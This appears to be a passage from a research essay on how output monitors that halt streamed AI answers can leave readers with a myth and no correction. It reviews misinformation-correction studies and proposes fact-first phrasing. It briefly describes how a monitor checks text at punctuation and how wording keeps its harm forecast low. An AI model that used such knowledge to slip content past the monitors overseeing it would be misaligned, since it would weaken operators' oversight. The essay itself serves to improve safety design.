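*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) is the nearest thing to a test of halted answers. The study used obscure claims that few participants would know. One group saw nothing, one saw only the claims, and one saw only fact-checks, which repeated each claim with the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". The last group saw the claims and then the fact-checks. A reader whose answer stops at the false claim is in roughly the same position as the group that saw only the claims.

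In the second of their three experiments, 939 participants rated their belief in the claims from 0 to 10. Some did so after a one-minute puzzle and others a week later. These were the averages for false claims:

| What participants had seen | Belief after a minute | Belief after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tested once) | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| The claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| The fact-check only | 2.37 | 3.99 |
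| The claim, then the fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |

After a minute, the uncorrected claim had done no measurable harm. After a week, people who had seen only the claim believed it 0.77 points more than people who had never seen it, and 1.24 points more than people who had also seen the correction. An operator who surveyed readers right after a halted answer could therefore miss the harm.

In a smaller first experiment with 371 participants, belief was again higher in the claim-only group than in the group that saw nothing (4.81 against 4.38), but the difference was not statistically significant. Ecker and colleagues suspect that a single exposure has a small effect that shows up in only some samples.

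A halted AI answer also differs from these claims, which looked like social media posts from invented accounts. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines and gets a myth in reply has more reason to believe it, especially if the reply ends in a full stop and looks complete. But that person is already thinking about whether the claim is true. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had much less effect on people who judged each statement's truth when they first saw it (g = 0.10) than on people who read passively (g = 0.47).

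### What remains after a correction

A correction does not always undo the effect of a false claim. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes the usual experiment. Participants read a news story about a waterworks that shuts down after fish die in the water. The story first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then retracts the claim. Many participants still agree that the company should take responsibility, a result psychologists call the continued influence effect.

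The continued influence of misinformation after a correction varies considerably in size. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports an experiment with 166 people in which the correction seems to have worked completely. People who read the misinformation and its correction relied on the misinformation no more than those who read only the correction. People who got no correction relied on it far more, and the differences between the three groups explained about a quarter of the variation in responses. *Did he or didn’t he?* tested false information about a person's character and found a small continued influence in one of three experiments.

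Researchers dispute how much corrections help with scientific claims. Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis reported an average "debunking effect" of d = 0.19, which was not statistically significant, and some later papers cited it as evidence that corrections fail. (Like g, d measures a difference in standard deviations.) But that average pools two comparisons. The first compares people who got a correction with people who saw only the misinformation. The second compares corrected people with people who never saw the misinformation, and counts any remaining false belief as a negative score. Butler and colleagues objected to the pooling. Chan and Albarracín defended it in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), but reported the first comparison separately as d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50).

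The relevant figure for a false stop is 0.39, because it compares readers who get the correction with readers who don't. It may be somewhat too high, since Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers leave studies of ineffective corrections unpublished.

### A denial without a reason

A monitor can also halt an answer after "it is false" but before the explanation, leaving the reader with only a retraction. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* explains that this may not be enough because people build a causal account of events. If a correction removes part of that account without replacing it, they often prefer the complete but wrong version to an incomplete one. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* summarizes studies in which explanations worked better than simple retractions, and detailed explanations better than brief ones.

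In the vaccine reply, the correction gap ends at the word "false", but the reader does not learn that the mRNA stays out of the nucleus until ten words later. An operator who delays a stop to let the correction through should therefore allow time for the reason too.

The same research is relevant to the notice that an application may show after a stop. According to *Debriefing works*, a general statement is typically not enough after researchers have shown participants misinformation, and they need to debunk the specific claim. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, a general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Cues that particular statements were false reversed the effect on average, so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones (g = −0.18). Plain labels had no reliable effect and feedback after the reading phase had the strongest,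 but these results rest on only five and seven effect sizes, respectively.

Deleting a false claim is probably a poor substitute for correcting it. In the second experiment by Ecker and colleagues, the original posts were gone by the time of the test. A week later, people who had seen only the claims still reasoned more in line with them than people who had seen nothing, even on questions that did not repeat the claims. Showing a claim briefly is not safe either. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.39 in studies that showed each statement for five seconds or less. Deletion does protect people who have not yet read the claim. Some readers might also take the deletion as a sign that the claim was false, but there seems to be no direct evidence on this for AI answers.

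### The feared backfire from repeating a myth

If repetition makes claims seem truer, a correction that repeats the myth might strengthen it. This fear comes largely from an unpublished 2007 study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, who gave people a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, many participants remembered myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine were less favourable than those of people who had not seen the flyer. Educators and journalists were then advised to avoid repeating myths.

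Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. Ecker and colleagues tested people who first met a claim in its correction, because the effect seemed most likely there. Their questions, again scored from 0 to 10, tested whether participants reasoned as if the claim were true. In the first experiment, people who had seen the correction scored slightly higher a week later than people who had seen nothing (5.40 against 5.06). In the second, the scores were almost equal (4.99 and 5.01), and in the third, with 408 participants, the correction lowered the score (4.74 against 5.11). *Correcting vaccine misinformation* also failed to replicate an earlier backfire effect from vaccine myths.

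Repeating a false claim may help to correct it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that a retraction worked better when it reminded readers of the original claim, perhaps because they then noticed the conflict and updated their understanding.

*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found one exception, in scenarios that made participants sceptical of the correction. A backfire effect appeared in their free-text answers but not on rating scales. Someone who distrusts AI companies could react the same way to a chatbot's denial.

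Most people seem willing to accept corrections from a chatbot. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 participants each discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model that argued against it. Their confidence in the belief fell by a similar amount whether the researchers described the model as an AI tool or as a human expert. But trust still matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct the economic misconceptions of 2,144 Americans. It was less persuasive if they had first read a warning that it was biased against their party.

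Protecting readers is therefore little reason to forbid a model from mentioning myths. A finished refutation is generally safe, even for someone who has never heard the claim. In the vaccine example, most American adults probably hadn't heard it, since only 36% in KFF's poll had.

### Whether order and timing matter

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, some saw it just after, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

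Tags shown after the headline reduced misclassifications by 25.3% compared with the control group, and tags shown with the headline reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown before it increased misclassifications by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in another. Brashier and colleagues think a late tag works as feedback, because people remember a verdict better once they have formed their own judgement.

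This result may not support beginning an answer with the myth, because a "false" tag before a headline doesn't tell the reader what is true, whereas a good answer can open with the fact itself. The participants also had to rate each headline as they read it, and the researchers acknowledge that the advantage might shrink among people who scroll without judging. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, a larger experiment with 5,228 people in four European countries, found only a slight advantage for debunking after the misinformation. Its early intervention warned readers about common misleading strategies, so it didn't state the fact either.

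Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared the two orders directly, using corrections with a full explanation:

| Participants | Material and timing of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 588 Americans | Two climate myths, tested at once | Fact-first readers gave a better estimate of the scientific consensus (89% against 77%; the correct figure was 97%). Two other measures showed no difference. |
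| 1,002 students on an online course | Four climate lectures, tested in the last week | No difference |
| 99 online workers | Short corrections on topics such as alcohol and flu, tested at once | No difference |
| 197 university students | The same corrections, tested after one or three weeks | Myth-first was slightly better |

In the last experiment, the largest difference between formats explained about 2% of the variation in belief. When the comparison included myths that the students had not seen corrected, the figure was 28%. Whether students saw a correction mattered far more than where it appeared. This is a strong reason not to stop an answer before the correction arrives.

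Newer research has found similar results for the "truth sandwich", which puts factual text on both sides of the myth. In *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp (2025) compared it with stating the myth and then the facts, in two experiments on cancer myths with 1,046 participants. Both formats were highly effective, and the sandwich had no advantage immediately or after two weeks. It may have other benefits. *Beyond Belief Correction* (2025) tested fact-checks of a health claim on 752 Dutch participants and found that people who read a truth sandwich thought better of the fact-checkers' intentions and were less resistant to reading more fact-checks.

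All these experiments let participants read to the end, so the results cannot show the main advantage of putting the fact first in a streamed answer.

### Stating the fact first

An operator could instruct a model to use the truth sandwich whenever it discusses a false claim. The model would state what is true, warn that a myth follows, give the myth, explain why it is wrong and end by repeating what is true. The format is known to work on readers who read to the end. König (2023), in *Debunking nutrition myths*, found that it reduced agreement with a range of myths about diet.

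The vaccine reply could become:

> mRNA vaccines do not change your DNA, because the mRNA does not enter the nucleus, where your cells keep most of their DNA. The claim that these vaccines change it is a common myth.

The opening is a positive statement instead of a denial because affirmations seem to last longer. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, belief in true claims that a fact-check had affirmed was about the same after a week as after a minute (5.71 and 5.56). Belief in false claims that a fact-check had rejected rose from 2.37 to 3.99 over the same period.

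The warning and the myth share a sentence with no comma between them. A monitor such as SentGuard, which checks at commas and full stops, would therefore read them together. If the answer stopped, the reader would have the following:

| Last words on the screen | What the reader has |
|---|---|
| "mRNA vaccines leave your DNA" | An unfinished sentence that makes no false claim |
| "unchanged." | The correct answer, without a reason |
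| "A common myth is that" | The correct answer and a warning, but no myth |
| "mRNA vaccines change your DNA." | The correct answer and the myth, labelled as a myth |
| "That is false" | The same, with an explicit denial |
| "most of their DNA." | The correct answer, the myth and the reason it is wrong |
| "after the vaccine." | The whole reply |

Stopping the original reply anywhere between the end of its first sentence and the word "false" leaves readers with the myth and no correction, which can't happen at any point in the revised reply.

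Stating the fact first also helps the monitor. The fact and the word "myth" are already in the prefix when the false claim appears, which should keep a forecast of harm low. This will not prevent every false stop. GPT-4 flagged a tenth of the complete refutations that Gligorić and colleagues gave it, and a monitor that reacts to keywords might flag the opening sentence, though a reader cut off at that point would still have the right answer.

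Stopping an answer right after the myth is the most worrying case, because the myth is then the last thing the reader sees. *One Dose Is Not Enough* suggests that this matters. Participants judged COVID-19 claims more accurately after seeing corrective infographics, but lost some of that improvement if misinformation followed. In the vaccine reply, the label "myth" should limit the loss if the reader remembers it.

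Readers who finish may gain nothing from the new order, and the experiment with delayed tests gives some reason to think they could lose a little. Suppose a monitor halts a share s of refuting answers at the myth, whichever order they use. If the fact-first order improves the outcome by c for halted readers and worsens it by d for readers who finish, it is worthwhile when

s × c > (1 − s) × d.

The week-later ratings from Ecker and colleagues give a rough value for c. A reader whose answer is halted at a bare myth resembles the claim-only group (5.06), and one whose answer is halted after the fact and a labelled myth resembles the fact-check-only group (3.99), so c is about 1.07 points. If the monitor halts 5% of refuting answers, the change is worthwhile only if it worsens other readers' ratings by less than about 0.06 points. If the monitor halts half of them, that limit rises to about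 1.07 points.

The 2025 truth-sandwich experiments found no disadvantage for readers who finish, though they probably would not have detected one as small as 0.06 points. Ending with the fact may prevent a disadvantage, since the truth is then also the last thing the reader sees. The rewritten reply is 12 words longer than the original, which adds about 0.4 seconds at 40 tokens a second. The rewrite seems worthwhile for an operator that streams health answers under a monitor with a rule on false claims.

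In a long answer, the model should label each myth as false in the sentence that states it, because a warning given only at the top may fall outside a monitor's limited context.

### When the model corrects its own error

Stating the fact first cannot help when the model gets the fact wrong. A model that answers "mRNA vaccines change your DNA" has no correct statement to put first. It can only retract the claim afterwards, and it may not do so.

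*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* links such retractions to whether a model internally represents its answer as true. The researchers adjusted the activations of Llama 3.1-8B, a small openly available model, to strengthen or weaken that representation. Without the adjustment, the model stopped writing right after its answer 74% of the time on one set of questions. This rose to 99% when they strengthened the representation and fell to 0.2% when they weakened it. A model that represents a myth as true will therefore often stop without reconsidering it.

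Readers respond well when a chatbot does correct itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk to a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the correction came from Drew, from a second chatbot presented as an expert, or from a web page.

Belief in the false statement fell by similar amounts in the three groups, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. People rated Drew as more trustworthy if it had corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than if the expert chatbot (4.79) or the web page (4.76) had corrected it. Every group received a correction, so the study cannot show how much belief would have remained if moderation had halted the answer before the correction.

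A monitor that stops a self-correcting answer at the false sentence therefore prevents the correction and probably loses some of the trust the model would have kept by correcting itself. A specific notice from the application could correct the reader's false belief about as well, but readers may then trust the chatbot less. For these answers, the operator has to either let the model continue or hold the text back until the retraction arrives. A model that writes hidden reasoning first may also catch the mistake there, before the reader sees anything.
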